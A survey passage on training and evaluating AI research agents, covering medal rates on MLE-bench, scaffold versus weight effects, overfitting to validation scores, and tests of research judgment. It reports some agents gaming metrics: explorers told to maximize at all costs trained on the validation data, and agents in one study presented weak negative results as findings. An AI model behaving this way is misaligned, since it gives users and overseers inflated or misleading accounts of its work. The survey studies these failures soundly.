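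The reinforcement learning stage updates the policy with the result of each experiment, without waiting for the whole attempt to finish. All the decisions since the previous result share one reward. The reward is −1 for an error caused by the model, −0.4 for a valid submission below the medal threshold, 1 for bronze or silver and 2 for gold. A valid submission also gains 0.2 if it improves on the previous one and loses 0.2 if it is worse.

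The table gives medal rates on MLE-bench Lite for the trained model, its untrained version and several others. The coding agent in the last column is Claude Code or Codex.

| Model | MLExpert's scaffold | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, untrained | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) |
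| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) |

Training added 34.8 points in MLExpert's own scaffold and 27.3 in Claude Code, so most of the gain carried over. This is much stronger evidence that training improved the weights than a comparison with a larger model, because comparisons between models can change with the scaffold. Nex-N2.5-mini, a model of similar size, beats the untrained Qwen model in one scaffold and loses to it in the other. MLExpert ties with GLM-5.3 in the scaffold used for training but trails by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

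Most of MLExpert's improvement came from imitation in two fine-tuning stages, which raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning added another 10.6 points. The percentages suggest three attempts at each of the 22 competitions. If so, reinforcement learning raised the count from 41 medals to 48 in 66 attempts, and luck could explain part of that gain. Applied to the same fine-tuned model, GRPO lowered the medal rate to 56.1% and a method similar to PPO lowered it to 60.6%.

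The Claude Code results cover only the untrained and fully trained models, so they cannot show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning carried over to Claude Code. Every run also had the same 12-hour limit, so the effect of the search budget is unknown. The untrained model might have closed some of the gap if it had run for several times as long.

### Changing the weights and the scaffold in turn

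Training and scaffold changes may fix the same mistakes, in which case the gain from doing both is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several combinations with Qwen3.5-9B on office work, not machine learning research. OfficeQA consists of questions about documents, and AutomationBench consists of business tasks that involve workplace software. VACE alternates between reinforcement learning and revising the scaffold's instructions, and keeps a revision only if it improves the current model's validation score.

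| Version | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights and scaffold | 32.1 | 50.3 |
| Scaffold revised | 35.3 | 61.6 |
| Weights trained | 38.8 | 66.1 |
| Scaffold revised, then weights trained | 40.7 | 65.4 |
| Alternating, every revision kept | 40.7 | 68.3 |
| VACE | 45.3 | 75.2 |

On AutomationBench, revising the scaffold added 11.4 points for the untrained model, but a model trained in the revised scaffold did no better than one trained in the original. Training therefore appears to add 15.8 points in the original scaffold and only 3.8 in the revised one. Someone who tested only one scaffold could report either figure as the effect of training.

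Alternating between the two brought further gains, and VACE scored 6.4 and 9.1 points above training alone. Testing the revisions mattered because 17 of the 44 proposed changes made the current model worse. One would have lowered the validation score on OfficeQA from 60.4 to 49.1.

Each row comes from one trained agent, tested three times, and OfficeQA has only 109 test questions. Qi and colleagues also suggest testing saved versions of the model with different versions of the scaffold. Running VACE's final weights in the original scaffold, and the original weights in its final scaffold, would show how much the final weights and final scaffold depend on each other.

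### What the earlier experiments held fixed

The next table applies the same questions to the earlier machine learning cases. The third column lists the resources each project limited or measured in its main comparison.

| Project | Held fixed | Counted as cost | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Kaggle scripts | Competitions and grader | Scripts or hours at test time | Untrained Qwen with the training budget and the same choice by test score |
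| Tian and Yang, reward rate | Starting model and competitions | Running time of scripts | Frozen model with each way of ranking the archive |
| Liu and colleagues, ML-Agent | Action format and coding model | Steps and time per attempt | Trained policy in another scaffold |
| Zhou and colleagues, miniature tasks | Scaffold, before and after training | Time per competition | Untrained model with extra search equal to the cost of training |
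| Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, predicted scores | Starting model, test tasks and eight attempts | GPU-hours of training | Untrained model with those GPU-hours added to its search |
| Baronio and colleagues, kernels | Test tasks and 16 attempts | Attempts at test time | Both sets of weights with many more attempts |
| Si and colleagues, idea generation | Starting code and executor | Number of ideas tested | Evolutionary search with untrained Qwen3-30B |
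| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, single problems | Model and total attempts | Every attempt, including those in training | Repeated runs of each version |

Zhou and colleagues also tested their models in scaffolds not used in training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' kernel experiment best separates the effect of training from that of the search budget, because the trained and frozen versions made the same number of attempts. It also compared the two versions both with and without reusing earlier solutions.

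Some of the missing comparisons would take little compute. Baronio and colleagues already had both models, so they could have sampled more kernels from each without further training. Giving Qwen3-30B the same evolutionary search budget as the frontier models would have required only a few hundred ideas per task.

### Current results on MLE-bench

Many of the frozen baselines in these papers are now far behind the best systems. Pro² Agent, which uses frozen Gemini models, has reached medal rates of 70.7% with 24 hours per competition and 76.0% with 48. Chan and colleagues reported 16.9% for the best agent in 2024. Chen, Peng and colleagues list similar 24-hour results for two other systems, AIBuildAI-2 with Claude Opus 4.7 (70.7%) and ScienceFlow with a DeepSeek model (70.2%).

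The official leaderboard maintained by Chan and colleagues lists a higher figure, 77.78%, for a system called Disarray, but marks the February 2026 entry for known leakage. Differences of a few points between other entries are also hard to interpret, because the teams used different models, hardware and time limits. *Praxist* (2026) therefore leaves the public leaderboard out of its comparison and compares only systems run on the same pool of hardware.

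Pro² Agent's two results come from one run each and correspond to 53 and 57 medals, so doubling the time appears to have added four medals. Medals are also a coarse measure, because a small change in score can decide whether an attempt wins one. In *MLE-World*, one search method had a gold-medal rate 9.8 points higher than another's but an average leaderboard percentile 4.4 points lower.

More time generally seems to help. *ScienceFlow* (2026) had won a medal in 35 of the 75 competitions by four hours and in 54 by the end. Both counts include a competition if any of three runs won a medal.

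The wins of Yang and colleagues' small models over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in AIDE are therefore weak evidence of how a trained model would compare with current agents. On MLE-bench Lite, Zhou and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model won medals in 6 of 22 competitions (27%) after training in ReAct, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.3% in MLExpert's scaffold. MLExpert's own fairly small model came close, at 72.7%, although it learned partly from larger models' attempts.

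Frozen frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 may also have had similar training before release, and only their developers could compare them with versions that lacked it.

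## Higher scores and findings that hold elsewhere

Even if a careful comparison shows that training raised an agent's scores, the agent may have found only settings that suit one dataset, or picked the luckiest of many attempts. Unlike the false speedups of GPU kernels, these scores may be measured correctly. But researchers usually want changes that also help on new data, with other models and at larger scales.

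Several 2026 studies tested how much of an agent's gain remains on data that did not guide it. They kept the agents' weights fixed, so their results show the effects of following a score without reinforcement learning.

### How selection inflates a score

Suppose an agent trains 100 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on 1,000 validation examples. Chance gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or 1.26 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent reports about 83.2%, although the chosen classifier would average 80% on fresh data. With 5,000 validation examples, the best score would overstate accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 3.2. The overstatement is also smaller in practice, because models tested on the same examples tend to get the same ones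 right.

Candidates usually differ in quality as well as luck. If their true accuracies have standard deviation $\sigma_q$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and both are normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead that is real is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With 1,000 examples and a true spread of 2 points, the winner appears to be 5.9 points above the average candidate, and 4.2 of those points are real. With a true spread of 0.5 points, the winner appears to be 3.4 points above average, but only 0.5 points are real. So selection works well early in a search, when candidates differ a lot. Later, when the agent makes small adjustments to a good script, most of the apparent gain can be luck.

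When an agent competes on Kaggle, the submission with the best validation score may not have the best test score. Toledo and colleagues, who developed the AIRA scaffold, found that choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised their agents' medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the loss from relying on validation scores, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that scored well on the test by chance.

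*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem mainly to noisy evaluation. Agents had computed their own validation scores, sometimes with bugs, and a lucky split of the data could make a worse solution score best. AIRA2 fixes the split once, hides the labels and scores every solution in a separate container. It uses one tenth of the labeled data to guide the search and another tenth to pick the final solution. Its average leaderboard percentile on 30 MLE-bench competitions rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72, so the longer search did no visible harm.

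### Rebuilding results from short prompts

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, measure overfitting directly on eight tasks, including image classification, language modeling and predicting income from census data. One Claude Opus agent, the explorer, repeatedly edits a training script and sees each version's validation score. A second agent compresses the strategy into a description of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A third, the reproducer, rebuilds the model from only this description and the training data. No agent sees the holdout set, which is used to measure how far the validation scores are inflated.

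The reasoning is that a short description has no room for the quirks of thousands of validation examples. Suppose the description comes from a set $\mathcal{M}$ fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on $n$ validation examples is then within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true error rate for every model the descriptions could produce. For 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 20 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and treat the token count as a practical measure of complexity.

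A second experiment gives a tighter guarantee by telling the explorer only whether each submitted model beats the best so far. With at most 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, and the same reasoning gives a margin of 4.7 points for 5,000 examples. A sharper calculation for classification reduces the margin to at most 2.5 points.

The explorers showed little overfitting. Validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks, even though some explorers ran for several hundred iterations. With one-bit feedback, the gap on the five classification tasks was between 0 and 1.9 points, and the explorers did at least as well on the holdout as those that saw full scores. The reproducer was able to reproduce 38 of the 41 successive best models from the 32-token descriptions. With a blank description, it only did about as well as the explorer's first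 version.

The standard for reproduction was lenient, though. A reproducer passed if the explorer's validation result was at most 5% better in relative terms, so 90% accuracy counted as matching 94%. The test therefore provides little evidence about the small gains at the end of a search, where luck matters most.

Bertran and colleagues also provoked overfitting by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score at all costs. The explorers trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. In all 38 of these cases, and in 6 of the other 64, reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the validation result. The method can detect blatant overfitting, but it is less clear how well it would detect subtler kinds.

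The holdout data came from the same source as the validation data, so the experiment did not test whether the strategies work on other datasets. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples each in the main experiments, while Zhou and colleagues' miniature road task had about 25 test images. Reinforcement learning may also carry more information from the scores into the agent. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method uses up to 25,600 scored attempts on one problem, and the weights it updates can hold far more information than a 32-token prompt.

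### Narrowing without weight updates

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transfer to other benchmarks in *Beneath the Diff*. In their loop, Claude Opus 4.7 proposes an edit to a training script or prompt program, and the loop keeps the edit if it improves one metric. The experiments may train a small target model, but Claude's weights stay fixed.

In mathematical reasoning, for example, the loop tracks accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and the outside benchmarks are ARC-Easy (science questions) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The table compares this loop with one that picks edits at random from a fixed list of 200 that Claude wrote at the start. Each outside gain is the gain inside the loop multiplied by the reported share that carried over.

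| Task | Claude: in loop | Claude: outside | Random edits: in loop | Random edits: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (reduction in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompt optimization (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

After 300 iterations, only 38% to 49% of Claude's gain carried over. These percentages are hard to interpret alone, since a point on one benchmark may not equal a point on another. The comparison with random edits is more informative. Claude adapted its proposals to earlier results, which roughly doubled the gain inside the loop but added little outside it. He et al. also tested 12 published improvements, such as rotary position embeddings, and 93% of their gain carried over. Only 11% carried over for eight edits designed to exploit the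 loop's metric.

Claude's edits also came to target a narrower range of things, though their text remained as varied as before. By iteration 200 of the pretraining task, 74% of accepted edits changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's settings, for example by lengthening the warmup from 200 to 220 steps.

He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the kinds of edit a model tends to propose and how often each kind passes the test. If the model proposes kind $c$ with probability $\pi(c)$ and the loop accepts it with probability $\alpha(c)$, its share of accepted edits is proportional to $\pi(c)\,\alpha(c)$. Suppose 60% of proposals are small tuning changes, which pass 30% of the time, and the rest are structural changes, which pass 10% of the time. Tuning then makes up 82% of accepted edits. The loop shows these edits to the model, and if the model's next proposals have the same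 mix as the accepted edits, tuning's share of accepted edits rises to 93%.

Narrowing therefore does not require weight updates. Selection by score can cause it when the loop feeds the winners back to the model, although these experiments do not separate the effect of selection from the effect of the history in the prompt. Si and colleagues' proposer narrowed without a history in its prompt, because training stored its past successes in the weights.

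When the loop was changed to favor rare kinds of edit and reject near-copies of recent ones, the share of the gain that carried over to a further set of held-out benchmarks rose from 41% to 67%. Checking an outside benchmark every ten iterations, and undoing edits when the gap grew too large, raised the share to 74%. The gain inside the loop fell by less than 2%.

In the runs of Zou and colleagues, variety was almost unrelated to the final score, but early convergence and focused exploration correlated with better results. This may be compatible with the result of He and colleagues, who used different benchmarks, whereas Zou and colleagues used held-out data from the same task, where a narrow search may do no harm. Runs may also converge early because they have already found a good direction, so the correlation does not show that narrowing helps.

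### Training data chosen by agents

Agents can also improve a model by choosing its training data. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents five rounds to improve three base models with about three to seven billion parameters each. In each round, the agent picks up to 40,000 examples from public datasets, and a largely fixed procedure fine-tunes the model on them. The agent then sees proxy scores in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code, but the reported result is based on hidden questions.

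Code is the only one of the five domains where the hidden test uses a different benchmark from the proxy. In the other four, both sets of questions come from the same benchmark, so the hidden test checks for overfitting to particular questions more than for transfer to new kinds of test.

Claude Code with Opus 5 did best. In the round with the highest average proxy score, its models scored 2.3 points higher on the hidden tests than the base models, averaged over all domains. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model lost 0.3. Claude Code's gains of 6.9 and 12.6 points in code on two of the base models are the best evidence of transfer here, but it lost more than 4 points in mathematics on those models.

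The largest gain was 14.8 points in medicine. Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to format, because the base model often failed to end its answer with an option letter. Learning the answer format helped on the hidden medical questions because they use the same format, although the agents' instructions had warned that it would not help on the hidden tests.

The gains were not steady. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the best proxy score came before the last round. Results also varied with the random seed. Codex's average code score on Qwen3-4B was 1.2 points below the base model's, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points across three seeds.

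Agents sometimes had better data available than they used. When a person chose from the examples an agent had collected, Qwen3-4B's mathematics score rose from 65.3 to 72.5, while Claude Code's choices lowered it to 61.0. However, the person's choices also lowered the model's science score from 31.9 to 25.9.

### Tuning and explanation

It would be unfair to dismiss an agent's result because it contains no new algorithm. Much human research also consists of small adjustments, and a better learning rate helps anyone training the same model. The strategies that Bertran and colleagues compressed worked on the holdout data, though they were mostly lists of familiar choices, such as an optimizer, a batch size and a network width.

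Feedback can also correct a mistaken belief. In one of Claude Code's runs, the agent chose short solutions, which let it fit more examples into its token budget, and the mathematics score then fell by 20.1 points. In the next round it chose long solutions, and the score rose above the base model's with a seventh as many examples. This suggests that the solutions should be about as long as the model's own answers, which other researchers could test.

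But a score does not reward the agent for knowing why a change worked. In the same run, the agent decided that economics questions with ten answer options and long written reasoning mattered most for finance. It used more of them, and the proxy score rose from 18.8% to 26.0% over three rounds. The cause could have been the economics, the ten-option format or the long reasoning. The score would have been the same whichever explanation the agent believed, but someone trying to improve a model's answers to legal questions would need to know which was right.

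### Checks on a finding

The following checks would help separate a general finding from tuning to one benchmark.

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score the final version on data that never guided the search | Selection on validation noise |
| Rerun the old and new versions with several new seeds | A lucky training run |
| Remove the changes one at a time | Useless changes or a wrong explanation |
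| Let a fresh agent rebuild the result from a short description | Dependence on the validation data or on details of the code |
| Apply the same changes to another dataset | Settings that suit one dataset |
| Apply them to another model or a larger one | Settings that suit one model or scale |

Small gains take many runs to confirm. Some of the single changes in Si and colleagues' nanoGPT search lowered the loss by only 0.003. If the standard deviation of the loss across seeds were 0.004, detecting such a gain with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 28 runs of each version. At 25 minutes on eight GPUs per run, those 56 runs would use about 187 GPU-hours. The best recipe from that search lowered the loss by 0.114, which a few runs would confirm.

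He and colleagues ran their loop again on a model with eight billion parameters, and 44% of the gain carried over to outside benchmarks, about the same as with one billion. This shows that the loop behaves similarly at both sizes. They did not test whether edits found on the small model would help the large one, which would require applying those same edits to the large model.

Researchers could apply these checks to a research agent's best recipes from before and after training. If the trained policy's recipes still scored higher with new seeds but not on a new dataset, the policy probably learned what suits the original dataset.

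## Testing judgment apart from execution

An agent may find a recipe that works on new data by choosing the right experiment early or by trying a hundred and keeping the best, so the recipe's success alone does not measure the agent's judgment. To measure it, researchers have to record the agent's choice before the result comes in and keep its coding skill from affecting the score. Si and colleagues did part of this by sending every idea to the same executor. Several 2026 studies score the choice itself.

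### Choosing between two directions in past work

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, use attempts that agents have already finished. When an agent tries a task several times, two attempts often begin in much the same way, then take different directions and end differently. Pan and colleagues cut the record at this fork and show a model the task, the work so far and a short description of each direction. The model picks one without running anything. The correct answer is the direction with the better recorded outcome:

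$$y = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,2\}} U(E_i)$$

Here $E_i$ is the evidence from direction $i$, such as test results, and $U$ turns it into a score. Other questions come from detours, in which a single agent tries one direction, fails and recovers with another. These questions test whether a model can foresee a failure that the agent did not.

The benchmark has 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine learning research. A language model proposed 4,657 forks, and other models acted as judges to filter them. The filter dropped a question if every judge could answer it from the wording of the two options alone, or if any judge that had read the full record disagreed with the label.

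Many models favor whichever option comes first, so each question appears in both orders and counts as correct only if the model is right both times. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 14 models, at 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.5%. Pan and colleagues compare these scores with 25%, the result of guessing at random each time. But a model that always picked the shorter description would give the same answer in both orders, and it would score about 50% if length had nothing to do with the outcome. The best models score only about ten points higher than that.

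Average accuracy was 62.3% on forks where a fact in the earlier work already ruled out one direction. It fell to 21.0% on forks where the answer became clear only after substantial further work. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest made little difference, changing GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and that of GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, by +2.2 points. This fits the limit Lee and colleagues proved for predictions made without running code.

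Some labels may also be wrong, because each direction usually has only one recorded outcome. Suppose direction A succeeds 60% of the time and direction B 40%. When only one of them succeeds, it is B 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16) = 31% of the time. The filter should remove many such cases. Two human reviewers agreed with the label in 170 of 172 clear verdicts, but they had already seen how both directions turned out. Running several continuations from each side of the fork would show whether the losing direction usually loses.

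### Training a model on the recorded outcomes

Pan and colleagues also tried to improve this judgment in Qwen3.6-27B. They gave a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, a description of the better direction and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained a student, which did not see the answer, to reproduce that reasoning:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, d, z_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t})\big)$$

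Here $x$ is the question, $d$ is the description of the better direction, $z_{<t}$ is the teacher's text up to token $t$, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. The recorded outcomes affect the weights only by determining which answer the teacher sees. The student learns by imitating the teacher, with no reward or advantage, and no new experiments run during training.

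The student's accuracy on questions from unseen tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same questions. When each order is scored separately, its accuracy rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. The student was therefore wrong in both orders on about 45% of the questions before training and about 23% after.

Oddly, the untrained model was wrong both times more often than right both times. Unreadable answers, which count as wrong, may explain some of this. The correct answer may also tend to be the less obvious direction, since the wrong option in a detour is one that looked promising to an agent, and the filter removes questions with easy answers. If so, the student could improve on unseen tasks just by learning to avoid the obvious option. Hiding the earlier work from the student and measuring how far its accuracy falls would help detect this shortcut.

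Better choices seemed to help with real tasks. Pan and colleagues turned the student's choices into written advice for an untrained copy of Qwen3.6-27B, which worked on 41 unseen programming tasks. Its success rate was 14.6% without advice, 33.7% with the student's advice and 39.0% with advice that was always correct.

But the forks came from earlier attempts at these same tasks, so the executor also learned from each note about a decision that had mattered before. That could have helped even when the recommendation was wrong. A comparison with advice from the untrained model would show how much of the gain came from training. The training and tests used only software engineering forks, so it is also unknown whether the student would choose better machine learning experiments.

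Reinforcement learning can train comparisons like these directly if the correct answers are known. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, and from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers published after the training period. Citations partly reflect popularity, so this does not show that the model can predict which experiments will work, but the same method could use experimental results as the answers.

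Fork questions could also test policies trained with outcome rewards. A model like MLExpert could answer the 112 research questions before and after its reinforcement learning stage, without running any experiments. With so few questions, a gain of less than about ten points could be luck. None of the training studies described so far includes such a test.

### Picking the change that works

*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) tested a similar choice with machine learning code. Its data are 296 pairs of proposed changes from the logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published papers. Both changes in a pair started from the same version of the code, but only one improved the score. A language model reads a description of each change, the reason it might help and how to implement it, then picks the one more likely to work. The model compares each pair in both orders, and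 if its two answers disagree, the result counts as no verdict.

Without any history, 79.5% of the verdicts were correct. Adding a store of past outcomes raised this to 84.2% without changing the model's weights. For each proposed change, the store returns similar attempts from the same task, each summarized in one line that states the change and whether it worked.

The store was much more helpful late in a run, after at least three successful changes. The next table compares ways of showing the history at that stage, with results averaged over three models.

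| History shown | Pairs with a verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 56.9% |
| All past attempts | 80% | 70.8% |
| The agent's reflections | 90% | 74.1% |
| A summary | 78% | 80.9% |
| Similar attempts only | 77% | 83.5% |

The model gave fewer verdicts with the store, which could make its accuracy look better than it was. Treating every missing verdict as a coin flip gives an accuracy of about 56% without history and 76% with the store, so most of the gain remains.

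Some labels are probably noise, because any improvement in the score counts as a success and late successes improved it by only 0.3% on average. Ji and Ding acknowledge that the late pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

They also used the store in live runs that improved the training code of nanochat, a small language model. All four versions used the same model to generate ideas and had 100 experiments of 30 minutes each. Proposing one idea at a time improved the score by 7.1% on average over five runs. Proposing several and running the first gave 6.9%, letting a model pick among them gave 8.4%, and adding the store gave 10.7%. The increase from 6.9% to 8.4% is good evidence that choosing among ideas helped, because both versions had a similar pool of ideas. The budget does not count the extra model calls, which come to 20 comparisons for each choice among five ideas.

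With the store, the agent can still revisit a setting after a change to it has failed. In one run, lowering the weight decay setting from 0.2 to 0.15 did not help, but raising it to 0.35 in three steps did.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, also had frozen models choose which candidates to run. The average score on AIRS-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, rose from 0.684 to 0.711. It reached 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing.

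### Forecasting and ranking their own experiments

Research agents also have to come up with the options. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. Each time, the model set a threshold for each experiment's result, forecast the probability of passing it, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were.

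Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, so that a model's weak coding would not count against its proposals. Other model calls checked the proposals for novelty and judged the results. They rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new.

Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if not. A lower score is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers.

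A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, forecast almost as well as the agents. The agents' scores were 0.006 better on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The agents had also read the paper's code and searched the literature, but this did not measurably improve their forecasts. One reason may be that each proposal had to be complete enough for another model to carry out, so it may already have contained most of what the agent knew.

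The rankings were not much more informative. The experiment an agent ranked first was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment it had written down first was the judges' favorite about as often, with a difference of 3 percentage points (confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them highly.

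Passing a self-chosen threshold would also make a poor reward, because it would teach agents to set low thresholds. In one case, four agents tested the same claim, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

Rewarding accurate forecasts would instead encourage the agent to propose experiments whose results it already knew. If the true probability of passing is $p$, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, where lower is better. This is 0 when the result is certain and 0.25 when $p = 0.5$.

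Language models gave all the quality ratings, and there is no human baseline. Two of the three judges were also among the six models tested. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they may have put less effort into the rankings than they would with a limited budget. The choice of executor also mattered somewhat, since the judges found 18% of Claude Opus 5.5's implementations unsound, compared with 3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

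### Experience kept in files instead of weights

An agent can also carry experience from one task to the next without training. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran two copies of the same agent on series of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting electricity data from different sources. One copy kept its conversation and files throughout the series, while the other started every task from scratch. Each task normally lasted 30 minutes.

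They scored every submission on hidden test data after the run and measured how quickly the agent found good solutions:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\,t_j \le t} r_j \, dt$$

Here $B$ is the time limit and $r_j$ is the score of the submission made at time $t_j$. An agent that finds a good solution sooner has a higher $U$, even if its final solution is no better. The table shows how many points the agents gained from keeping their experience, on a scale from 0 to 100.

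| Agent | Search over time ($U$) | First solution | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly better final solution. Much of the gain in $U$ came from reaching a valid solution earlier. Kimi K3, for example, had its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner. Having a solution that scores 70 for an extra 9.2 of the 30 minutes adds about 21 points to $U$, roughly Kimi K3's whole gain.

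When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of reaching a first solution sooner and of that solution being better, none of the agents still had an advantage. The agents therefore seem to have carried over mostly working code and familiar procedures, which help with execution. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because an agent that starts with a better solution has less room to improve.

The smaller gains are uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain in $U$ varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the average gain for either GPT model.

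In another experiment, each task began with a fresh agent that could read only short cards with lessons from earlier tasks. Compared with cards from an unrelated series, relevant cards improved the first solution for three agents and made it worse for Sonnet 4.6. They did not reliably improve the final solution. Some cards were too specific and kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker kind of model.

These experiments do not show whether training would do better. One could test this by training a third copy on the results of the earlier tasks and giving it no files. Any improvement could still come from familiarity with the setup, as could the held-out gains of trained policies.

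### Frontier models with undisclosed training

Besides choosing among experiments, research judgment includes deciding what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on these decisions using the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about language model personas and the other about detecting changes in tabular data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and more for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work.

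The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors' early ideas. They then gave up on the most ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model calls.

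AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward for reinforcement learning. They also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold had almost all the same problems, so a fault in the first scaffold is less likely to explain them.

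Frontier models do much better when the goal is fixed and easy to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which each new Claude model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from better ideas, better code or more attempts.

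Anthropic also ran a test similar to the fork questions. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of moment, even the 64% rate would fall to an average of about 42%, so the human's choice would still be preferred more often. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so these figures depend on Claude's estimate of what would have happened.

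*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight research tasks. It measures how much computing a model needs for its experiments to match the best expert's score, so a model that needs half as much has twice the "experimental taste". By this measure, the taste of frontier models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Better execution could explain part of this improvement, since a model that writes fewer faulty experiments may waste less computing.

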